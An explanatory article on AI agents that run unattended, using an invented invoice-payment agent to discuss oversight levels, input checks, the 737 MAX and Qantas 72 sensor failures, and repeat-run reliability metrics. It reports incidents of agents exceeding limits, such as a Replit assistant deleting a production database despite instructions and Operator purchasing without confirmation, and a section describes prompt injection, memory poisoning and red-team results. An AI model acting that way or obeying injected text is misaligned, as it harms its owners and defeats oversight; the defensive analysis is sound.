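# AI systems that run unattended: reliability, constraint enforcement and the oversight that remains

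## What an unattended AI system is

An unattended AI system starts, decides and acts without a person prompting it or approving each action. It starts in response to a sensor reading, a scheduled time or a message from another program. Companies use such systems to check on servers, send reminders and sort incoming email. Most people know AI as an assistant, which waits for a question and returns an answer for its user to read. Both kinds of system can use the same language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. They differ in the software around the model and in whether a person reviews its output before it has consequences.

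Machines ran without an operator long before language models existed. An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose from a glucose sensor while the wearer sleeps. Some fighter aircraft carry software that takes the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. Trading programs place and cancel orders on stock exchanges faster than any person could follow. These older systems mostly work from numbers, such as a glucose level or a price, and from rules that engineers wrote in advance. A language model can also work from an email or a scanned document, which makes it possible to automate a good deal of office work that nobody had managed to turn into a fixed procedure.

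### One run, from trigger to record

An invented example makes the parts easier to see. A company hands the payment of its suppliers to an AI agent, meaning a language model with access to software tools that let it take actions as well as write text. The agent works through 2,000 invoices a night under three rules:

- **R1:** pay only into approved accounts.
- **R2:** keep each supplier's total for the day under a cap.
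- **R3:** pay only for goods that, according to the documents, have arrived.

Rules of this kind are constraints: the system's actions must never break them, whatever its task.

The night's work begins with a trigger, the event that starts a run, which here is a scheduled time of one in the morning. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists two other common triggers, background jobs and webhooks (messages that one program sends to another when something happens). An "always-on" agent is idle most of the time and only seems always on to its users. Triggers can go wrong before the model has done anything. If every source of events calls the agent directly, two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. Anthropic therefore recommends a durable inbox, usually a database table, where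 events wait until a worker program picks them up.

The agent then reads its data. For a £1,200 invoice for 40 cartons of printer paper, the data might include the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note, the supplier's bank details and the ledger of payments already made that day. The model uses these to decide whether to pay the invoice, hold it or look for a missing document. The decision may take several steps. Anthropic describes an agent as working in a loop, without a fixed script, where it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts.

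At this point the model has only proposed a payment. A gate can then compare the payment with the rules. A gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. If the payment passes, the software sends it to the bank. If the system is not allowed to decide, or is unable to, it can pass the invoice to a person, which is called escalation. At the end of the run, the system records what happened. An accountant may read that record in the morning, but the next run will certainly read it and treat it as an accurate record of what the company has paid.

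The three rules need different kinds of check. For R1, the software looks up whether the account number is on the approved list. For R2, it sums the day's payments to the supplier, adds the new one and compares the total with the cap. Ordinary code can do both, and will give the same answer every time it gets the same data. R3 needs judgement. Suppose the delivery note reads "38 ctns, 2 to follow" above an illegible signature. This probably shows that most of the goods arrived, but whether the company should pay the full amount, part of it or nothing depends on reading the note together with the order and the supplier's terms. No formula settles that, so the check on R3 involves the same kind of fallible reading as the decision it checks.

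A run can also fail because of something outside the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) stresses that a deployed AI system consists of data, software, tools, memory and human oversight as well as a model. If the company's list of approved accounts is out of date, the agent can read every document correctly, satisfy R1 and still send the money to the wrong account.

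### Why an error costs more when nobody is reading

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an assistant whether the paper invoice is safe to pay, and the assistant overlooks the two missing cartons and says yes. The clerk may still catch the mistake by remembering the short delivery or glancing at the note. If the payment agent makes the same mistake at one in the morning, the £1,200 has left the account by the time anyone is at their desk, and the company has to reverse the payment.

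*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, draws the same contrast between chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on what they have read, and agents, which can cause it directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes three incidents that illustrate the difference. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, which could do damage only once somebody followed it. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live one that a business depends on, despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the required confirmation. The last two products work for a user who has just given them a task, but even a user who is close at hand can't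 help much if the agent acts before they can intervene.

A person reading an AI assistant's answers can catch errors but sometimes misses them. Pan and colleagues describe how a maintenance assistant could retrieve an outdated procedure, present it as current and have a technician carry it out, without any single component appearing to have failed. An unattended system runs without that reader, so any checking has to be done by software or by people who review its work later.

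Volume makes this more serious. A person who spent one minute on each invoice would need more than 33 hours for a single night's batch, which is a large part of the reason for using an agent. If the agent wrongly pays one invoice in a thousand, two bad payments go out every night, or about 730 a year. Many of these would be silent failures, which are wrong results that raise no error. The bank accepts the transfer, the ledger balances and the log shows a completed payment. Somebody has to go looking to find the mistake, whereas an assistant's user at least has the answer in front of them.

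### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in overseeing an AI system. When a human is in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, as when a user reads every answer from an assistant before acting on it. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves actions or watches while the system is working, although someone may read the record afterwards. In unattended systems, humans are either on the loop or out of it.

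People were grading automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for regulation. Scales for AI differ in where they divide the levels. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four, from an application that needs confirmation before each further step to one that is "human-out-of-the-loop". In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) have five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only in certain risky situations. If the payment agent sent every invoice above £10,000 to a manager and paid the rest, it would be at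 the approver level but still unattended for most of the night's work.

In the five-level scale, Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever or whatever makes the initial request. The user may be another AI agent, so user involvement does not guarantee human involvement. If a second program gave the payment agent its approval, the finance department would be no more involved in the decision than before.

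Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability. A very capable agent can ask before every step, while a weak one that can only use a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision. The payment agent could operate in any of the three positions with no change to its model or tools. Commercial products already offer such settings. In HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, actions require approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues found that agents with an automatic trigger can run in the background without approval.

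A person is on the loop only if they can step in, which requires being awake, noticing the problem in time and having a way to stop it. If the payment run takes four hours, the agent handles an invoice about every seven seconds, and a night-shift employee watching the payments could do little more than notice that something had gone badly wrong. If there is no night shift, people are out of the loop, whatever the company calls the arrangement. There may also be no way to intervene. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four had none even though they run autonomously.

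### How common unattended operation is

Hard numbers are scarce, and the most detailed ones cover a single developer's customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by a model to use a tool, for instance to read a file or send a message. The calls came through the company's public API, which customers' own programs use to access its models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify each call and checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

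By this measure, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

In the first of these figures, "involved" is a much looser test than "in the loop" as defined above, because a transcript can contain a person's words when nobody is steering the agent. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, which would leave at least a quarter of the calls with no visible human involvement. The estimates could also miss people, because a customer may have staff who review the results at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe. Measured involvement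 was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones.

The 0.8% also depends on counting calls rather than tasks. To pay one invoice, the example agent might make five calls to read documents and a sixth to send the money. The first five are harmless, but every payment requires the sixth, which is hard to undo. Software engineering, where people can usually test and undo a change, made up nearly half of the sample, and long coding jobs weigh heavily in it because each involves so many calls. So even if few calls are irreversible, there could be a fair number of agents whose whole purpose is to do something irreversible. The most autonomous groups of calls included routine system health checks, automatic meeting reminders and cryptocurrency trading for profit, though the researchers could not tell whether the trades were real.

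Anthropic measured the length of runs in Claude Code, its programming agent, where it can follow a whole session. It timed each turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. These were all interactive sessions, in which a person had typed the request, so the figures show how long people will leave an agent alone with a programming task but exclude jobs that start automatically.

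Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), also leaves out non-interactive use. The researchers call such use "a substantial share of activity" and say measuring it is a priority for future work. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions they studied, each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

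Evidence from outside the company points to growth, though it is indirect. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools for agents by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and financial transactions were a fast-growing area among the higher-stakes ones. But a download does not prove that any agent ever called the tool, let alone without supervision. The evidence from Staufer and colleagues is more direct. In six of their 30 products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, a deployed agent can start on an event such as a new email or a database change and complete its task with no human involved. This shows that unattended operation is an ordinary feature of business software, but not how many customers switch it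 on.

The largest deployment with published figures may be Anthropic's own. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, out of more than a billion decisions that month. People still direct this work, and by Anthropic's account Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of it that the company measured, but the check on each individual action is almost always automatic. A second monitoring system reviews activity afterward and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

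## Checking input that no person has looked at

An unattended system makes only the checks that somebody built into it. An accounts clerk who opens an invoice, by contrast, tends to notice a total ten times the usual amount or a delivery date from three years ago, even without meaning to check.

Five checks are common: format, permitted range, freshness, agreement with an independent source, and similarity to the data the developers tested the system on. They get harder to build in roughly that order.

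### Format, range and freshness

A format check tests whether data is in the expected format. On an invoice, for example, the amount must be a number, the date must exist, the currency must be a recognised three-letter code and the account number must have the right number of digits. The check catches garbled scans, empty fields and sudden changes in other people's software, such as a supplier's new billing program that puts the date where the total used to be.

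Well-formed data can still be wrong. Suppose a Danish supplier bills the company 1,200 kroner, worth about £140, and the software that reads the invoice records the currency as pounds, its default. The record shows an amount of 1,200.00 and a currency of GBP, and both fields pass validation. The payment also satisfies the company's three rules: the account is on the approved list, £1,200 is below the supplier's daily cap and the goods have arrived. This silent failure costs the company more than £1,000.

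A range check sets a lowest and a highest acceptable value. If the company allows anything from £1 to £20,000, the check will stop a misplaced decimal point that turns £1,200 into £120,000, but it will pass the Danish invoice. Limits based on each supplier's history would do better. If this supplier has never billed more than £300, a figure of £1,200 stands out. But the same limit would hold up the first genuine large order the company places with that supplier. Stopping an acceptable action like this is called a false block, and letting an unacceptable one through is called a miss. Narrowing the range generally means fewer misses and more false blocks.

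Freshness is the age of the data compared with a limit, and the right limit depends on how fast the facts change. A supplier's address may stay correct for years, but the ledger of the night's payments goes out of date in seconds, because the agent pays an invoice about every seven seconds. R2 depends on the running total, and a copy of the ledger that was ten minutes old would be missing more than 80 payments.

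Old data passes a freshness check when it carries a new timestamp. If a program copies the list of approved accounts into a new file every midnight, the file is never more than a day old, even if nobody has updated the list since spring. The check has to use the time somebody last confirmed the contents, so the system must store that separately from the time the file arrived.

### Comparing independent sources

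The purchase order would expose the Danish error, because it gives the price in kroner. It is an independent check because a buyer at the company wrote it before the invoice existed. If the software had filled in the order from the invoice, the two would agree even if both were wrong. The delivery note is only partly independent, since the supplier printed it and the company added only the signature and any handwritten corrections.

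Engineers have developed methods of comparing inputs most fully for sensors. A system with one sensor cannot distinguish a plausible wrong reading from a correct one. With two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can use the reading that two sensors agree on and keep running.

Adding a second sensor can make a system much less likely to act on a bad reading but more likely to shut itself off, and adding a third can make both rare. Suppose that each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and that the failures are independent. A system with one sensor acts on a bad reading once in 1,000 flights. With two sensors, a system that shuts itself off whenever they disagree can act on a bad reading only if both fail, which happens once in a million flights. But it shuts off whenever either one fails, on about 2 flights in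 1,000. With three sensors and a majority vote, the vote is unreliable only if at least two fail, which happens on about 3 flights in a million.

All of this assumes that failures are independent, but two sensors can ice up in the same cloud. Similarly, two copies of a language model can misread the same smudged digit, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is wrong to multiply their failure rates as in the calculation above.

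### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when an automatic system relies on one source of input. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had an automatic trim function called MCAS. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), the MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than its predecessor's, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any action from the pilots.

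Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air plane it used the left sensor, which read 21 degrees higher than the accurate right one, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official report by Indonesia's transport safety committee. A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor, and an engineer had installed it the day before the crash.

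The simpler checks would not have been enough. The unit that passes on the sensor readings can detect a broken wire and stop labelling the reading as valid. A bent vane or a bad calibration leaves the circuit intact, so the unit still labels the wrong number as valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data, and it is the same kind of error as the Danish invoice. A freshness check would not have caught it either, because the readings were live. A range check might have helped on the Ethiopian flight, where the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees, far above the angle at which airliners stall, while the right showed 15.3, as the Flight Safety Foundation (2019) reported from the preliminary investigation. The Lion Air error was harder to catch this way, because it produced the sort of high reading that MCAS was designed to respond to.

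Boeing accepted a single sensor because it had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which allowed a failure rate of up to 1 in 100,000. The next category up, "hazardous", requires a rate below 1 in 10 million, and KNKT notes that this generally means taking measurements from two sensors. From the MAX fleet's short record, KNKT estimated about one sensor failure per million flight hours, which is within the limit for "major" but about ten times too frequent for "hazardous". The estimate is rough because it is based on so few flights.

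The "major" rating depended on the pilots responding correctly within three seconds, which Boeing assumed they would, following FAA guidance. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew took around 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out that they should cut off the electric trim. The next crew never worked this out. Neither crew was warned that the sensors disagreed, because the display software gave that warning only on planes whose airline had chosen an optional gauge.

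In their final report of December 2022, the Ethiopian authorities also said that a probable cause of the crash was MCAS repeatedly commanding the nose down after a wrong angle-of-attack reading (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The US National Transportation Safety Board contested the report two days after its release.

In the redesigned software, the flight computers compare both sensors and switch off MCAS for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for the different airflow on the two sides of the fuselage. To handle smaller disagreements, the software uses what the FAA calls middle-value selection. It compares the two current readings with its own previous output and uses the middle value. If the sensors read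 4 and 9 degrees and the previous output was 3, the new output is 4. If the second sensor then swings down to 0, the three numbers are 4, 0 and 4, and the output stays at 4. Because the previous output serves as a third sensor, this method works well against a reading that jumps about but poorly against one that is steadily wrong.

If a sensor's circuit fails outright, the computers ignore that sensor and MCAS continues on the other one. The response can be more lenient than for a disagreement between the sensors because an electrical fault shows which sensor is bad. The FAA also considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the redesign limits any resulting activation to a single command.

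Two sensors are enough here because pilots can fly a 737 safely with MCAS switched off. The Airbus A330's flight controls need accurate angle-of-attack data all the time, so the aircraft has three units to supply it. Even three units did not prevent an accident on Qantas Flight 72 in October 2008. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. The flight computers compared all three units, and when one strayed from the other two, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled isolated spikes very well but failed when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

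Many of the spikes probably arose when the unit labelled the value of one quantity as another, much as the invoice software put pounds on a price in kroner. The comparison worked as designed, but the way the computers behaved after it had a weakness that peer reviews, simulations and a safety assessment had all missed. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours, and Airbus has since redesigned the software.

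### Data unlike anything in the tests

An invoice can pass every check so far and still be a kind the agent has never handled. Suppose the company tested its agent on English invoices, and one night a Polish one arrives, correctly filled in, with a total that matches the order. The agent may read it correctly, but nobody has evidence that it will. Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the stated conditions under which tests have shown that a system works. Pan and colleagues include in the envelope the intended users, the expected inputs and the tools the system relies on, and they count the test evidence only while those conditions stay materially the same.

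Software can detect unfamiliar data by turning each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar documents get similar lists, so the software can measure how far a new invoice is from the nearest ones in the test set. To set a limit on that distance, the company could also measure 999 ordinary invoices that were not in the test set. If *k* of these are at least as far out as the new invoice, the new invoice scores (*k* + 1)/1,000. If four are, for example, it scores 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the company holds every invoice that scores 1% or less, it should expect to hold about 20 out of 2,000 every night, even if all of them are ordinary.

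That calculation assumes that new invoices arrive as if drawn at random from the same pile as the 999. Pan and colleagues warn that streaming data breaks this assumption because neighbouring items depend on one another. A new supplier may send 50 invoices in one evening, and the check will hold all of them or none. Gradual change over weeks is a different problem that calls for monitoring rather than a check on each item.

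This check measures unfamiliarity, not error. The Polish invoice may be entirely correct, and a second copy of an invoice that the company paid last week would look familiar even though paying it would be a mistake.

### When text in a document acts as an instruction

Ordinary software treats the contents of an amount field only as an amount. A language model receives the company's rules, the request to process an invoice, and the invoice itself all as text. It has learned to follow instructions in text, and its basic design doesn't guarantee that it will follow only its owner's instructions. Many legitimate invoices include the words "payment due immediately" to state the supplier's terms, but an agent that took them as an order might pay before checking the delivery. Deliberately planting text for a model to follow as an instruction is called prompt injection.

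The simplest defence is to mark the untrusted text. The software puts labels around each document and adds an instruction to treat whatever is inside them as information only. It must also prevent documents from containing copies of the labels. Marking takes little effort, but it works only to the extent that the model follows that instruction.

Screening adds a separate detector, which looks for instructions in incoming text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of screening combined with a second safeguard. A detector scans what the agent's tools return, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning to the model's context if something looks suspicious. A classifier then checks whether each proposed action fits what the user wanted. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios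 ten times each on the software available in July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data. With both safeguards on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex programming agent with automatic review, 5.83% succeeded.

Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol with full access let through 19.03% of attempts, and the Claude models averaged 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. The automatic review therefore removed about 70% of the successes against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models' own resistance explains nearly all of their result, and too few attacks succeeded without the screening to show how much it added.

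Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, using the standard rule of thumb of three divided by the number of attempts. But the attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario usually come out the same way, the upper limit is closer to 4%. Trajectory Labs' attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the current models might succeed more often.

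Anthropic says its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for each tool call. For the payment agent, false blocks would probably be a bigger drawback of screening than the extra computation. An ordinary supplier message such as "Please note our new bank details" looks very much like an instruction.

A more thorough defence is to plan the actions before the model reads any untrusted data. For the payment agent, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the order, compare the two, look up the account and then either pay or hold. Ordinary code carries out these steps in order, and the model that reads the invoice can only fill in blanks, such as the total and the invoice number. Text in the invoice then cannot add a step or choose a different account, but it can still make a value wrong, so the values still need the earlier checks. Pan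 and colleagues list a similar control, state-machine orchestration, which restricts an agent to a fixed set of stages and permitted moves between them.

A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. If the delivery note reads "38 ctns, 2 to follow" and the plan has no step for a partial delivery, the agent has to hold the invoice. An agent free to choose its own steps might have found the supplier's terms and worked out the right amount. A fixed plan suits paying invoices because nearly all invoices need the same steps. An agent that investigates server faults has to decide what to do next from what it has just read, so its designers can plan much less in advance.

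Untrusted text can also remain in an agent's memory after the run in which it arrived. If the agent saves some of that text in a note about a supplier tonight, it may treat the note as the company's own knowledge tomorrow. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which attackers used an agent's stored memory to steer its later actions, and recommend recording where each stored item came from and how much authority it carries.

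### What to do when input fails a check

The system can wait, use the last good value for a stated time, skip the item or stop. Waiting makes sense when the data is probably on its way, for example when the warehouse has not yet scanned a delivery note. The wait needs a deadline, or the invoice may sit in the queue until the supplier complains.

Reusing the last good value works for data that changes slowly. If tonight's exchange rates fail to arrive, yesterday's will usually be close enough, and the company might allow their use for 24 hours. It should be much more reluctant to reuse an old list of approved accounts, because the missed update may have removed a fraudulent one. An insulin pump that loses its glucose signal can rely on the last reading for a much shorter time, and needs a simpler operating mode to fall back on. The Qantas flight shows why designers must also decide what happens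 when the time limit expires and the next value is also bad.

The system can skip a bad item when the other items do not depend on it. One unreadable invoice need not delay the other 1,999, provided it goes on a list that somebody reads in the morning. The system should also count what it skips and stop the run if the count is unusually high. Three skipped invoices may be normal for one night, but 400 probably have a common cause, such as a change in the software that reads them. The run should stop immediately if the ledger or the list of approved accounts fails a check, because every later payment depends on them.

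Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and abstains or asks a person. Companies need to measure their agents the same way. If managers judge the payment agent by the share of invoices paid by morning, every correctly held invoice lowers its score, and its developers can raise that score most easily by loosening the checks.

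## How consistently AI models perform when runs are repeated

Even after an invoice has passed the input checks, a language model given the same invoice, order and delivery note on two nights can pay on one and hold on the other. Developers mostly report average accuracy, the share of test tasks that a model gets right, often from one attempt at each. This average is a reasonable guide for an assistant, whose user can ask again when an answer looks odd, but it is much less useful to the owner of an unattended system. Two agents with the same average can differ in how often they get a whole night's work right and in whether anyone can predict where their errors will be.

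### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent pays an invoice in seven steps, such as reading the total, finding the order and looking up the account, and gets each step right 90% of the time. If any wrong step makes the payment wrong, the agent has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of paying correctly. To get 99.9% of payments right, it could get only about one step in 7,000 wrong.

The same multiplication applies to the night's batch of 2,000 payments. A 99.9% success rate produces an average of two errors a night, and the whole batch is correct on only about 13.5% of nights, or roughly one in seven. To get a perfect batch on 99 nights out of 100, the agent could make no more than one error in about 200,000 payments. Confirming an error rate that low would take a very large number of test runs.

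Both calculations, like the earlier one for sensors, assume that failures are independent, but real failures often share a cause. Suppose one invoice in ten is scanned so badly that the agent gets all seven steps wrong, and it makes no mistakes on the rest. Each step still has a 90% success rate, but 90% of payments now succeed. If instead no invoice ever has more than one wrong step, the failures are spread over 70% of the invoices and only 30% of payments succeed. A 90% success rate for each step is therefore compatible with a payment success rate anywhere from 30% to 90%. Multiplying the step rates also underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its mistakes and corrects them before paying.

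Whether errors are independent affects how they are spread across nights, but not the average of two a night. The agent might make no errors for 19 nights and 40 on the twentieth, when a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices. The batch would then be free of errors on 95% of nights, and somebody is far more likely to notice 40 wrong payments at once than two a night.

### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

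The measure pass^k is the chance that all of *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed, while pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, then pass^k is *p*^*k* and pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At an 80% success rate, pass^5 is 33% and pass@5 is 99.97%.

Pass@k makes sense when something can pick out the good attempt. A developer can ask for five versions of a program, test them all and keep one that passes. The payment agent's attempts can't be screened this way, because the first one sends the money.

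These measures also separate agents that have the same average accuracy. For example, two agents might both be 60% accurate on 100 tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and always fails on the other 40, so its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 60%. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding on any task each time it runs, which gives a pass^5 of 8% and a pass@5 of 99%. If the tasks were processing invoices, a company could run the first agent unattended on the kinds it always gets right and send the rest to a clerk, but it couldn't safely leave any invoice to the second.

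OpenAI has reported how often GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it launched in November 2026, answers a question correctly on all five attempts (pass^5). The test, AA-AnalystAgent, asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The model got 62.5% of the questions right all five times, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy could be as high as 92.5%, if it got every remaining question right on four of the five attempts.

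### How Princeton tested 15 models

In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured much more than whether models succeed repeatedly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates airline customer service. The agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's policies, and the test compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The Princeton group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

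Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the instructions as a hurried person might type them, with typos and abbreviations. They renamed data fields and changed date formats. They also made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, through timeouts, server errors and similar faults. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

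The study uses twelve metrics in four groups, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The ranges below are the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
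| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Instructions | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
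| Predictability | Calibration | How well confidence matches the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
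| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were, where there were any | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five gets 0.36 for that task. Three successes give 0.04, and only five successes or five failures give 1. The formula is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)².

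An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The least accurate agent on the dashboard got 16.7% of tasks right and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the best. Using five runs per task also inflates the score. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is one half, the formula should give 0, but five runs can never split evenly and sometimes all agree, so the average score is 0.2. An early version of the study used a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so its outcome-consistency figures are too low.

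### What has improved and what has not

The Princeton researchers' overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, where the tools and rules are fixed, and barely visible on GAIA, where the agent has to navigate the web on its own. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but the researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The results do not cover later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

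Outcome consistency is among the measures that have improved least. Even the best score, 0.87, means that the agent had mixed results on between a seventh and a fifth of the tasks. Agents mostly chose the same types of action from run to run but often changed their order. For the payment agent, that could mean checking the delivery note before sending the money one night and after sending it the next. A count of the actions in the log would be the same on both nights. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

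Some of the variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers set it to zero where they could, which left only minor sources of variation, such as the order in which busy servers do their arithmetic. Agents running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, do not let users change the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so they may have run with more randomness than the older ones, which could hide part of any improvement in consistency. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

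Robustness looks much better, with most models scoring close to 1 when tools fail or formats change. However, the fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool makes up to three attempts to recover from a fault before the agent sees it, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees a lasting fault on only about 2% of calls.

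Reworded instructions caused more problems, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a very different search. This matters less for the payment agent than for a chatbot, because the company writes the agent's instructions once and every run uses them. But an employee who tidies up the wording may change which invoices the agent pays, so they should test the new version as carefully as the old one.

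The newest models broke far fewer of τ-bench's rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model, a concern for anyone building a payment agent. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule on 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, therefore scores 0.995, even though at 2,000 invoices a night it would break a rule on 40 of them. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. They used GPT-4o to find and grade the violations, and it can make mistakes. A company can check payment amounts more reliably by having ordinary code compare each payment with the order before the money is sent.

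Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and there are only 26 airline tasks, so each is nearly 4% of the total. The researchers used only one agent design for each benchmark, and the same model might behave differently with other software around it. For GAIA, they had to close three routes, including copies on public websites, by which agents could look up the answers and so appear both accurate and consistent.

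### Whether models know when they will fail

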